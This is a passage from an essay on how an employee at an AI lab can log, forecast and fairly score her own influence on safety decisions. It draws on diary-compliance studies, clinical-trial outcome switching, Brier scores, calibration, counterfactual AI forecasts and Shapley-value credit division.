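Carlsmith's post gives Marr a reason to log her routine work as well as her large projects. He argues that someone who joins an institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing. If the institution does more harm than good, their presence probably does too, unless the particular direction of their work outweighs this. On that view, Marr's ordinary contributions need at least as much attention as her attempts at influence. Carlsmith also thinks that parts of the AI safety community have been too fastidious about safety work that might speed up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides.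 A log of routine work can't settle that question, but without one Marr would be comparing a detailed list of her good deeds with a vague sense that her other work might have done some harm.

### Back-filled entries

Marr may fall behind, write up several weeks at once and backdate the entries. Arthur Stone and colleagues caught patients doing this in a study of 80 people with chronic pain, which American Family Physician reported in 2002. They gave each patient either a paper diary or a handheld computer, and secretly fitted the paper diaries with devices that recorded when patients used them.

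*Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003), a fuller report on this research, describes patients who had to make three entries a day at set times for 21 days. Those with paper diaries handed in cards for 90% of the set times, with dates and times within fifteen minutes of the schedule, but the devices showed that they had kept to the schedule only 11% of the time. On 32% of the days, they did not open the diary at all, yet their cards for those days showed more than 90% compliance. Patients with the electronic diary, which stamped the time on each entry, made 94% of their entries on schedule.

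The timestamps may be only part of the reason patients kept to schedule, because the electronic diary had other features designed to help them do so. Some of the researchers also worked for Invivodata, a company that supplied electronic diaries for clinical trials. People do not always back-fill paper diaries. *Paper or plastic?* (Green, Rafaeli and colleagues, 2006) describes a study in which signals at random times prompted people to write in paper diaries. The times they reported matched the signals too closely to have been made up. In two further studies, paper and electronic diaries produced nearly equivalent data.

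Marr has no researcher sending her signals, and back-filling would damage her record more than it damaged the patients' diaries. A patient who fills in Monday's card on Friday may misremember how much pain he had. If Marr writes a forecast after the executives have decided, she already knows the answer, and her figure would probably move toward it, as the students' figures did when they misremembered their Nixon forecasts.

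She should therefore use software that adds the date and time itself. If an entry is timestamped after the decision, she doesn't score it as a forecast, but she still counts it as an attempt and marks it as late. Otherwise, she could remove a failure from the denominator by recording it late. The timestamp is enough for her own use, but proving the date to someone else requires more evidence. Her duty of confidentiality also limits where she may keep the entry.

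### Switched outcomes

Even with a genuine forecast on file, Marr could later judge herself by something else. Medical researchers face the same temptation. Before a clinical trial starts, they are supposed to publish the outcomes they will measure, so that they can't choose the flattering ones afterwards. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether researchers do what they planned. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared each report with the plan from before the trial.

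In 58 of the 67 trials, the researchers departed from their plan without disclosing it in the report. They had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes, which are the main results a trial is designed to measure, and 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that these were new. Goldacre and colleagues gave no opinion on the researchers' motives or on whether the misreporting would harm patients, but concluded that readers were likely to be misled because the journals had publicly endorsed guidelines against misreporting. They also cite an earlier review in which eight studies had looked at how switching outcomes affected statistical significance. In about half the trials, switching had favoured significant results.

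Switching can produce a false success even when nobody intends it. If ten safety practices at Marr's lab each have an independent 10% chance of improving over eighteen months whatever she does, the chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. She will therefore usually find a success if she waits to see which one improves and then remembers having cared about it, compared with only a 10% chance if she names one practice in advance.

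The COMPare team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed the replies from 20 teams of trial researchers. One team answered that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone had seen the results, although the trial was already under way. This defence has some force, because the team couldn't have chosen outcomes to suit data it hadn't seen. But Marr will pick up hints about her results from replies, rumours and her manager's expression from the day she sends her proposal. She therefore has to fix her resolution rule before she acts, not just before the executives decide.

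Other replies referred to plans that the public could not read, or to several plans that disagreed. One trial's public registry entry listed different outcomes in February and July 2015, and its June protocol matched neither. Marr needs one authoritative copy of her record for the same reason. If she has a notebook, a file and a letter to a friend, each stating a slightly different aim, she can decide later which one she had really meant.

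Choosing the date gives similar freedom. One trial report gave patients' depression and anxiety scores at intervals up to 24 months, none of which the researchers had named beforehand. The COMPare team counted 21 undeclared outcomes, but the researchers objected that repeated measurements of the same thing should not count separately. The total does depend on how one counts, but someone who is free to choose the date can still choose which result to report. Marr's lab might run its tests early in June, drop the practice in September and restore it in December.

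She can avoid this by reviewing the record on the last working day of every third month. Each time, she resolves the entries that have come due, checks who has been using her software, and looks through her calendar and sent messages for attempts she forgot to log. If she reviewed the record only when she felt like it, she might do so mainly after a success or on a day when she wanted to resign.

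She can still change her mind. Under CONSORT, the reporting guidelines that all five journals endorse, researchers may change an outcome during a trial if they say so and explain why. The COMPare team therefore counted openly declared changes as correct reporting. In its own study, the team added two outcomes that were not in its original plan and told readers so. It also published its working sheets, which let other people find two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had reported.

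Marr can amend an entry in the same way, as long as she never overwrites it. Suppose that on 20 March she learns that the security team asked for the same change in February. She adds a dated note that explains this and raises her estimate of the chance that the test would come first without her from 15% to 30%. She leaves the old figure in place. Once the executives decide, she can add comments but can no longer change the forecast or the resolution rule.

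### A public statement of intentions

Carlsmith published his post about joining Anthropic on 3 November 2025, about two weeks before he was due to start. He wrote it partly to let readers see how far his choice was an endorsement of the company, not to record his impact. But the post is public and dated, and it says what he hoped to do, so readers can use it to see how much of a thoughtful statement could be scored later.

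On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Carlsmith had hoped to help design. It names him and Amanda Askell as lead authors and credits many other contributors. A forecast that he would help to write it would resolve as "yes", but that would not measure his counterfactual impact on the text. The document appeared only about two months after he was due to start, so other people may have settled much of it before he arrived. To estimate his own effect, he would have needed a note from his first week on which passages he expected to change and how they would probably read without him.

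His condition for leaving, which concerned his public writing, is harder to score. Carlsmith's newsletter lists four posts in the seven weeks up to 12 November 2025 and four more in the next five months, up to 9 April 2026. One of the later posts is about slowing down AI development, so he has kept writing about subjects that are awkward for an AI company. He has also published less often, though seven weeks is too short to establish his normal pace. He didn't say how much he wanted to write, so we can't tell whether four posts in five months is enough.

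Other statements are too vague for any outcome to contradict. Carlsmith put the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, which could mean 10% or 90%. He expected the company to influence his views and, reasonably, did not promise to resist every change. But his estimate could fall from 60% to 15% and still fit what he wrote. When a reader asked about his shares, he replied in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would accept them for now, keep thinking, and perhaps give them up later. He did not say when he would decide or what event would settle the question.

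The post also leaves out Carlsmith's thinking about whether he might do better work elsewhere, which he considered the most likely reason he would leave. He wrote that much of his uncertainty concerned these alternatives but that he would not explain his thinking about them, perhaps for good reasons. Marr can and should include such comparisons in her own record, because an alternative that looked attractive when she turned it down may be hard to recall fairly three years later. Carlsmith described the job partly as a way to get more direct data on whether Anthropic was the best place for him, but he did not say when he would review the data and decide.

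Some judgements are hard to reduce to a rule written in advance. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race to build more powerful AI, and a reader asked what conditions would justify it. The same reader quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, gave his personal view on a similar question. Karnofsky said he could not set the threshold at any particular test result. He would want to know how good the safeguards were, whether the model showed signs of malice, and whether a pause would persuade anyone else to stop.

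Not every question can reasonably be given a resolution rule. Marr can't list every circumstance in which she would want her lab to stop, and a rule that tried to would probably be wrong. But she can decide in advance what question to answer and when. After every release, she could write down whether she thinks the lab should continue, what evidence she relied on, and what she said the time before. If her standard for stopping rises each time the lab comes close to it, she will be able to see that in the record.

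## How can expected influence be forecast and scored?

When friends ask Marr why she took the job, she says she will make the lab safer. No outcome could prove her wrong. If one of the lab's models causes an accident, she can say it might have been worse without her, and if none does, she can claim some of the credit.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts about events at least ten years ahead. He learned little, partly because many were too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy. Marr can avoid this problem by rewriting her claim until a stranger with access to the lab's files could tell whether it came true.

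| Wording | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| I will make the lab safer | Any event at all |
| The lab will test its models earlier | Which tests, and earlier than what |
| The lab will finish the cyberattack test before it sets a release date | Which model, by when, and whether a shortened or early run counts |
| By 30 June, the test log will show a complete run on the final version of the next model, dated before the executives' written decision on the release date | Nothing |

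Each rewrite leaves out some of what she cares about, since a lab could pass the last test and still be dangerous, but it gives her a forecast that can be proven wrong.

### Choosing the event

The forecast event should not include its own cause. *AI predictions for 2027*, a list of past and current forecasts from the annual State of AI Report, includes one from 2025 that opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm and sway certain elections in 2026. Opposition did become a campaign issue, but the State of AI Report graded the forecast only a partial success because nobody had yet established an effect on the results. Marr would have the same trouble scoring "the lab will test earlier because of me", so she should forecast only that the lab will test earlier.

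She should also choose an event that requires somebody to give something up. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-made forecasts, uses a common measure of success for a group of AI safety projects. A project succeeds if a named outsider takes a publicly documented action that depends on the project's work and requires the outsider to give something up. For one project, this means that two leading labs or government institutes document their use of its tools in official model evaluations. Passing citations and attention on social media do not count. The equivalent for Marr would be an executive who accepts a later release date or assigns engineers to the tests, rather than one who only thanks her for a thoughtful proposal.

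Finally, the event should not depend on work that Marr may not get round to. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, gives an example in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Its researchers gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would estimate a clean-water programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. They had too little new data by then, so they had not updated the estimate. If Marr forecasts that "my review will show fewer rushed tests", she can put off a bad result by not writing the review.

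### Why adoption is too weak a target

A change at the lab has several stages, and Marr can forecast each one. These figures are invented, and all are conditional on her arguing for the change.

| Stage | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The agenda for the executives' meeting on 12 April includes her proposal | 50% |
| One-off success | The cyberattack test on the next model comes before the release date is fixed | 35% |
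| Adoption | Within eighteen months of her joining, the lab's written procedure requires all dangerous-capability tests before it sets a date | 30% |
| Survival | The lab adopts the procedure in that time and follows it without exception for the next year | 12% |

The early stages give her quick feedback, but they are weak evidence of influence. A company may invite her to every meeting out of politeness and change nothing. Adoption is stronger evidence, but the procedure may not outlast the first delayed release, and executives can keep its text while they grant exceptions or shorten the tests. Her rule for scoring survival must therefore use the dates in the test log, not the wording of the procedure. If the lab releases no model that year, the procedure has not come under pressure, and she should mark the forecast void instead of counting it as a success.

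The last two figures imply that she gives an adopted procedure a 40% chance of lasting the year (0.12 ÷ 0.30). She could record that 40% directly, as a forecast that becomes void if the lab never adopts the procedure, but she has to say that it is conditional. Otherwise, "survives: 40%" beside "adopted: 30%" could be read as a contradiction, since a procedure can't survive unless it is adopted.

The survival forecast also takes a long time to resolve. If the lab adopts the procedure in month eighteen, Marr won't know whether it survived until month thirty, and she may have left by then. For this forecast she should prefer evidence she could still see from outside, such as testing dates in the safety reports that labs publish with new models, if her lab's reports include them.

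### Forecasting with and without the push

In her entry of 1 March, Marr gave a 35% chance that her lab would run the cyberattack test first if she sent her proposal, and a 15% chance if she did not. The difference of 20 percentage points is the influence she claims.

The 35% indicates influence only when compared with the probability of the same event without the proposal. A colleague who also gave 35% with the proposal, but 34% without it, would be claiming almost no credit.

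The two figures must describe the effect of sending the proposal, which is easy to confuse with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a staff member asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an event mainly caused by AI doing more than $1 billion of damage, both if the United States passed a law by the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced models and if it did not. The model gave about 62% with a pause and 8% without one. The forecast assumed that lawmakers would pass a pause so quickly only after a severe shock, which would also make heavy damage more likely, rather than that the pause itself would cause disasters.

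Statisticians write the chance of Y in cases where X happens as P(Y | X), and the chance of Y if somebody makes X happen as P(Y | do(X)). Marr needs the second. Suppose that, whatever she does, the lab tests first half the time in good weeks, when a sympathetic executive is in charge, and a tenth of the time in bad weeks. If she speaks up in good weeks and stays silent in bad ones, the lab will test first 50% of the time when she speaks up and 10% of the time when she doesn't. She would appear to have raised the chance of testing by 40 percentage points when she had no effect on it. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, written by a FutureSearch employee, describes the same problem for donors, who pick projects they expect to succeed, so their gifts are a sign of success as well as a possible cause.

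Marr can avoid the trap by imagining the same week with the same executives and changing only whether she sends the proposal. She should still account for how other people would react to that change. The security team, for example, might argue harder if she kept quiet. FutureSearch similarly instructs its forecaster to allow for the fact that other donors may step in when one declines.

FutureSearch thinks that paired forecasts reflect cause and effect only when one specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision will be made soon, and it is hard to reverse. It bases these conditions on experience, not theory. Marr's choice to send the proposal meets most of them, because the choice is hers, she knows the lab, and she can't unsend an email. But if she chooses to stay silent, she can change her mind the next morning. She therefore needs to define what her "without"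 figure assumes, for example that she does her ordinary work and does not raise the timing of the test before 30 June.

New information usually changes both the "with" and "without" figures. In her note of 20 March about the security team, Marr raised only her "without" figure, to 30%. If she leaves her "with" figure at 35%, her claimed influence falls to 5 points. But the security team's support also makes success more likely with her proposal. If she raises her "with" figure to 45%, her claimed influence is 15 points. Her dated note should give both new figures, even though she will score the originals.

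### Only one of the two forecasts meets reality

Once Marr sends the proposal, her "without" forecast can never resolve. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) point out in *ForecastBench-Sim* that forecasters usually can't score counterfactual questions because only one world happens. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same problem for organisations that ask experts to forecast the results of several options and then choose one. No proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest probabilities) can evaluate forecasts for the rejected options.

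Ordinary scoring therefore tests only half of Marr's claim. It can show whether 35% was reasonable, but her score would be the same whether the other figure should have been 15%, 2% or 34%.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who care what an organisation decides and may shade their forecasts to influence the decision. If Marr wants to stay at the lab and uses her record to justify staying, she is both the expert and the organisation. She then has a reason to lower the "without" figure, because doing so makes her look more influential without hurting her accuracy.

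She can partly check her forecasting habits by logging, each time she withholds an objection, how likely she thinks the lab is to make the change she wants anyway. Since she stays silent in these cases, she can compare each forecast with what the lab does without her objection. If she keeps giving 15% and the lab makes the change 40% of the time, she has been underestimating how often it does so without her. When she does object, a score can't show what would have happened if she hadn't, so she needs evidence about what caused the lab's decision.

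### The Brier score

For the forecasts that do resolve, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here n is the number of forecasts, p<sub>i</sub> is the probability she gave to event i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The cyberattack test did come first, so Marr's 35% adds (0.35 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.42, to the sum before she divides by n. Her 15% adds nothing to the sum, because she sent the proposal.

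Suppose she also makes ten smaller requests, such as asking a team to run one of her tests by a certain date. She gives each a 70% chance of success, and four succeed.

| Forecast for all ten | From the four successes | From the six failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (Marr) | 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 | 6 × 0.49 = 2.94 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 | 6 × 0.25 = 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 | 0.24 |
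| 20% | 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 | 6 × 0.04 = 0.24 | 0.28 |

Marr scored worse than she would have by forecasting 50% every time. The best constant forecast was 40%, the share that succeeded. Her score was higher than that forecast's by the square of her error, (0.7 − 0.4)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.09. But nobody knew the share until the results were in, so 40% is not a fair benchmark.

A fairer comparison is a base rate, the frequency of success in similar cases, set before she starts. If her starting statement notes that colleagues had succeeded with two of ten such requests in the past two years, she can compare her forecasts with a constant 20%. That forecast would also have been wrong, but less so than hers. Simple rules are often hard to beat. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars and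 economic growth. He found that the experts were overconfident, reasoned in self-serving ways about what might have been, and struggled to outperform even simple statistical models.

The comparison also keeps Marr from being impressed by good scores on easy questions. If she gives a 95% chance that her manager will answer each of her emails, and the manager nearly always does, her Brier score will be excellent, but so would the score of a base-rate forecast.

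### Calibration, luck and linked forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If Marr is well calibrated, about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely should happen. Her four successes in ten requests are a fair reason to suspect overconfidence, but the sample is small and the result is well short of proof. If each request really had a 70% chance and the outcomes were independent, she would still see four or fewer successes about 5% of the time.

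She can also work out which success rates fit the result. If she treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 20% and 65%. Her forecast of 70% is just outside this range, but the range is so wide that she can't tell whether she should have said 60% or 25%.

Both calculations assume that requests succeed or fail independently, which is seldom true inside a company. If the ten requests were five pairs that succeeded or failed together, the chance of four or fewer successes would rise from 5% to about 16%. If all ten depended on whether one executive kept her job, a well-calibrated forecaster would see no successes 30% of the time. Marr should therefore note which forecasts depend on the same person or event, and count them as less evidence. The stages of a single change are also linked, so if a lab never adopts her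 procedure, that counts as one disappointment rather than two.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not very useful. Someone who gave each of the ten requests a 40% chance would match the overall result of four successes without knowing which requests would succeed. Suppose she had instead given five of them 60% and seen three succeed, and given the other five 20% and seen one succeed. She would be equally well calibrated, but her Brier score would improve from 0.24 to 0.20. Forecasters use the term "resolution" for this ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Resolution is more valuable to Marr than calibration because it helps her decide which arguments are worth having.

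### Open Philanthropy's forecasts on its grants

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the few organisations that have kept such scores on their own decisions for a long time. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016 to state the predictions implicit in their decisions and check them later. Coefficient Giving continues the practice.

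Prieto (2022) explains the method and reviews the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. The staff member who recommends a grant can fill in a short table with a prediction, a confidence level and a date. For example, they might give a 70% chance that by 1 January 2018 the grantee will have staff in at least two European countries apart from the UK. Later, usually when the grant comes up for renewal, the same person marks the prediction "True", "False" or "Not Assessed".

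By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 382 true, 361 false and 115 not assessed, and had not yet scored the other 487. The 743 predictions marked true or false had an average Brier score of 0.217. This was somewhat better than 0.25, a reasonable benchmark because about half of the events had happened.

They were fairly well calibrated. Events they gave a 0–10% chance happened 12% of the time, and those they gave 70–80% happened slightly less than 70% of the time. They were clearly overconfident above 90%, where only slightly more than half of the events happened, but there were only eight of them. Their resolution was poor, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Staff usually made a forecast in seconds or minutes, and Prieto reports a colleague's guess that reflection alone can improve calibration, while resolution requires research into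 each case. If so, Marr can expect decent calibration from a few minutes per entry, but not much skill at telling which outcomes are more likely.

GiveWell had a similar experience. Its researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and in the 198 that had resolved, they were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about those they thought unlikely. For example, events they gave a 10–20% chance had an average forecast of 17% and happened 25% of the time.

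Prieto acknowledges limits in Open Philanthropy's figures. People who score their own predictions may unknowingly settle ambiguous cases in their own favour. Around 45% of the predictions that had come due had no true-or-false result, and there is no reason to think these were a random sample.

The table also has a larger gap for Marr's purposes, because it records how likely an outcome is if Open Philanthropy makes the grant but not how likely the same outcome is without it. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the money had made a difference.

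### Partial successes and graders

Some results will be neither a clear yes nor a clear no. For example, the team might finish nine-tenths of the test before the executives set the date. One well-known public scorecard gives half a point for such results.

Every year the State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. Each prediction is supposed to state an event, a threshold and a deadline. It is graded as a partial if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or who was responsible. By the 2026 edition, the report had graded 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partials. How partials are scored matters more for the ten predictions made in 2025,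 where two hits, five partials and three misses give a rate of 20% or 45%.

The authors publish a one-line reason for every verdict and advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. The reasons support this advice. In 2023, they predicted that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election. A year later they marked it partial, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." They had also predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. That had not happened yet either, but they marked it a miss. In another case, they predicted that a type of image-recognition model would match a record of 90.88% accuracy and gave themselves a hit when one reached 89.53%.

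Such decisions may add up even if they are honest. Readers can at least use the published reasons to dispute them, which they couldn't do with only a percentage. However, the report's predictions don't include probabilities, so readers can't calculate a Brier score or check whether the predictions that came true were made with more confidence.

Half credit can give a probability forecast a better score than a complete success would. If Marr gave an event a 70% chance and it failed, the forecast adds 0.49 to her total. If she calls the result partial and sets the outcome at 0.5, it adds only 0.04, compared with 0.09 for a complete success. Regrading two of her six failed requests this way would improve her Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24.

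She can avoid this by writing a separate yes-or-no forecast for each degree of success that matters to her. She might give 35% to a complete run before the date and 50% to a run that covers at least half of the test cases. If the team finishes nine-tenths of them, she scores the first forecast "no" and the second "yes". A late result counts as a miss, as it does in the report, which attributes most of its misses to timing. Marr can note that the lab made the change two months after her deadline, but the answer to that forecast remains "no".

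Somebody else should grade Marr's entries if her duty of confidentiality allows it, ideally a person who gains nothing from her success and does not report to her. The grader needs the resolution rule and the evidence but not her probabilities, because knowing that she gave an event 90% may make the grader more lenient about a near miss. If she has to grade alone, she can at least grade every entry on the review date and write down a reason, as the State of AI Report does. If the evidence doesn't settle an entry, she should mark it unresolved and report the number of unresolved entries, so that readers can see how much the score leaves out.

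### Asking an AI for both figures

Marr might ask an AI system to estimate the chance of success without her, the figure she is least able to judge fairly. AI systems are now very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with records of exceptional accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, a weakness the institute had acknowledged. Either way, the benchmark tests predictions of what will happen, whereas Marr wants to know what difference an action makes.

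The best evidence on that comes from randomised trials. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six AI models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, and asked them to predict the effects without searching the web. Vivalt then compared the predictions with results published after each model's training data ended.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, predicted 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%. By contrast, *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 human forecasts about 100 research projects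 and found that people overestimated effects on average, and that more confident forecasters were less accurate.

So AI can forecast causal effects, at least for well-described trials. Marr's case is less like those trials. Vivalt's models read detailed plans and tended to do better with longer ones. They also predicted averages over many people, whereas Marr wants to know how three executives will respond to one proposal. A model that has never seen the lab's files has little information to base a forecast on, and she may not be allowed to show it any.

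Other tests suggest ways such a forecast could mislead her. An AI asked to play the executives might sound just like them and still predict poorly what would change their minds. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that choosing prompts by how realistic the simulated answers looked made the estimates of effects worse. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 policy evaluations with known results and found that telling them to reason step by step helped about half as much when the true effect was counter-intuitive (13.8 percentage points) as when it was obvious (26.7).

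Only in a simulation can researchers observe what happens both with and without a change in a single case. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, used simulations this way with human forecasters in a programme on counterfactual questions. Lee and colleagues do the same for AI with Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and play on to see what follows. They describe their causal results as demonstrations, and the decision-makers in their game are simple computer opponents rather than executives.

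FutureSearch has gone furthest towards the kind of forecast Marr wants. It forecast the chance that each of 18 AI safety projects would succeed by the end of 2028 at three levels of funding. The forecasts cost $57 in total. With no donation, it gave ControlAI, a campaign group, a 39% chance of getting 250 parliamentarians from certain countries to back its campaign. The chance rose to 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. Across the projects, full funding raised the forecast chance of success by between 3 and 31 percentage points.

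FutureSearch has checked its forecaster on thousands of other questions, but nobody has yet checked these differences, and the results in 2028 will show only what happened at the level of funding each project received. The forecasts without a donation are also uncertain. When FutureSearch gave an ordinary AI agent the same instructions for three of the projects, its forecasts for that case were 4, 16 and 17 points higher than FutureSearch's. The median gain FutureSearch attributed to full funding was only 13 points.

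If Marr uses such a tool, she should ask for both figures before she sends her proposal and file them beside her own. Suppose the AI gives a 40% chance that the test will come first without her, and she wrote 15%. She can't tell which is right, but she can read the AI's reasons, which may include a rival cause she left out of her entry.

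## How can a change be traced to one person?

Marr had forecast a 35% chance that her lab would finish the cyberattack test before setting the release date. It did, finishing the test on 28 April and setting the date on 3 May. But the security team had asked for the same change, a government testing body wanted early results, and a fault in the model had delayed the executives' decision by three weeks. Her Brier score depends only on her forecast and whether the event happened, so it doesn't show which of these made the difference.

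She can estimate her own part by asking what would have happened without her, looking for traces her influence would have left, comparing similar decisions, choosing some of her requests at random, or asking the people who decided. The methods that give cleaner evidence tend to work for fewer of the decisions she cares about.

### When several people object

The but-for test checks whether an outcome would have happened without a given person or act. It gives odd results when several people push for the same thing. Suppose Marr and two colleagues object to a release and the executives cancel it. If any one objection would have been enough, the outcome was overdetermined. The executives would still have cancelled if any one of the three had stayed silent, so each has a but-for impact of zero, even though together they stopped the release. If the executives would have ignored any two objectors,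 each of the three has all of the impact, and their claims add up to three cancelled releases, though only one was cancelled.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, always divides the total exactly. Each objector's share is the difference she makes when she joins those before her, averaged over every order in which they could join. Three people can join in six orders. When one objection is enough, the first person to join makes the whole difference, and when all three are needed, the last does. Each person comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so each gets a third in both cases.

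*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines another measure, a degree of responsibility based on how close a person came to being decisive. It equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her act decided the outcome. In the voting examples of *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), each winning voter has a degree of 1 after a 6–5 vote but 1/6 after an 11–0 vote, since five others would have had to switch sides before her vote decided the result.

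| What it took to cancel the release | But-for impact | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three objections | 0 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| All three objections | 1 each | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Marr's test results and an objection from either of two colleagues | Marr 1, colleagues 0 each | Marr 1, colleagues 1/2 each | Marr 2/3, colleagues 1/6 each |

The last row shows that the Shapley value is not always an equal split. Marr makes the difference whenever at least one colleague has arrived before her, which happens in four of the six orders. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, finds the same proportions for a job with two qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation gets two-thirds of the work's value and each applicant gets a sixth, whereas either applicant's but-for impact is zero.

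Sempere thinks people should also use the Shapley value to choose what to do. He imagines twenty people who can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or each work alone on a project worth 10. If each person counts the whole 100 as their own impact, they will all join, and the group will produce 100 units. Counting only their Shapley share, which is 5, would lead them to work alone and produce 200 in total.

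In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against choosing what to do by comparing one's share of each result. In one example, four people can together rescue a hundred others, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. Her equal share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so if she compares shares she will leave, and fifty more people will die than if she had stayed.

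Both examples depend on what the other people will do. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes this point about a similar case. If one of Sempere's twenty withdraws and the rest then turn to their own projects, the total rises from 100 to 200, so by ordinary counterfactual reasoning she should withdraw. If the rest will stay whatever she does, the total falls from 100 to 10 when she leaves, so she should stay. A reader commented under the post that dividing credit and deciding what to do are different tasks.

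That distinction seems right, and Marr needs both measures. When she decides whether to object, she should estimate the but-for difference, given what her colleagues are likely to do. When the three of them report what they achieved together, the Shapley value keeps their claims from adding up to three cancelled releases. Sempere's example is still a useful warning against everyone crowding into one effort because each can claim full credit for it. Before they act, the three can agree that each will object to something different.

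Marr's objection can be worth making even if the outcome turns out to be overdetermined, because she rarely knows beforehand who else will speak. If each of her two colleagues has an independent 80% chance of objecting and one objection is enough, hers has a 4% chance of being decisive, since both colleagues would have to stay silent. If the executives need to hear from all three, the chance is 64%. Parfit came to a similar view. In 1984 he had argued that two people who each fire a fatal shot act wrongly because of what they do together, although neither changes the outcome. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to joint effects and argued that people should act on what they have reason to expect, so they should try if there is any chance that enough others will join in and trying has no downside.

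The choice of measure matters for harm too. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the first copy does all the damage. Each has a but-for impact of zero and a Shapley value of a tenth of the harm. Marr might excuse the testing software she gave to the training teams by saying that a colleague would have supplied the same thing. If she does, she can't also claim a third of the credit for stopping a release that her colleagues would have stopped without her. She should use the same measure for the good and the harm in her record.

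### Traces of influence

Marr still needs evidence to answer the but-for question. Process tracing is a method from political science for explaining single events. The researcher works out what evidence each possible explanation would have left, then looks for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, building on work by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

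A "hoop test" checks for evidence that must be present if an explanation is true. If Marr's proposal changed the executives' minds, at least one of them must have heard of it before they decided. If none of them had, her explanation is wrong, but passing the test doesn't confirm it. A "smoking gun", such as an executive's email saying that the proposal had changed her mind, strongly supports the explanation, though its absence proves little. A "straw in the wind", such as a polite thank-you note, makes the explanation only slightly more or less likely. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but Marr will seldom find one.

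The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis, a method for organising such evidence. It involves listing the steps by which a programme is supposed to work, gathering evidence for each, and considering what else could have produced the result. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, by Befani and Mayne, combines the two methods to increase confidence that a programme had an impact, not to measure its size. In Marr's case, the steps are that her manager passes on the proposal, an executive reads or hears about it, the executives discuss it, and the discussion changes what they do. If neither her manager nor anyone else passed it on, she doesn't need to check the later steps.

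She can also quantify the evidence with Bayes' rule, which combines an initial probability with the strength of new evidence. She would use it to estimate how likely it is that the executives would have set the date before the test if she had not sent her proposal.

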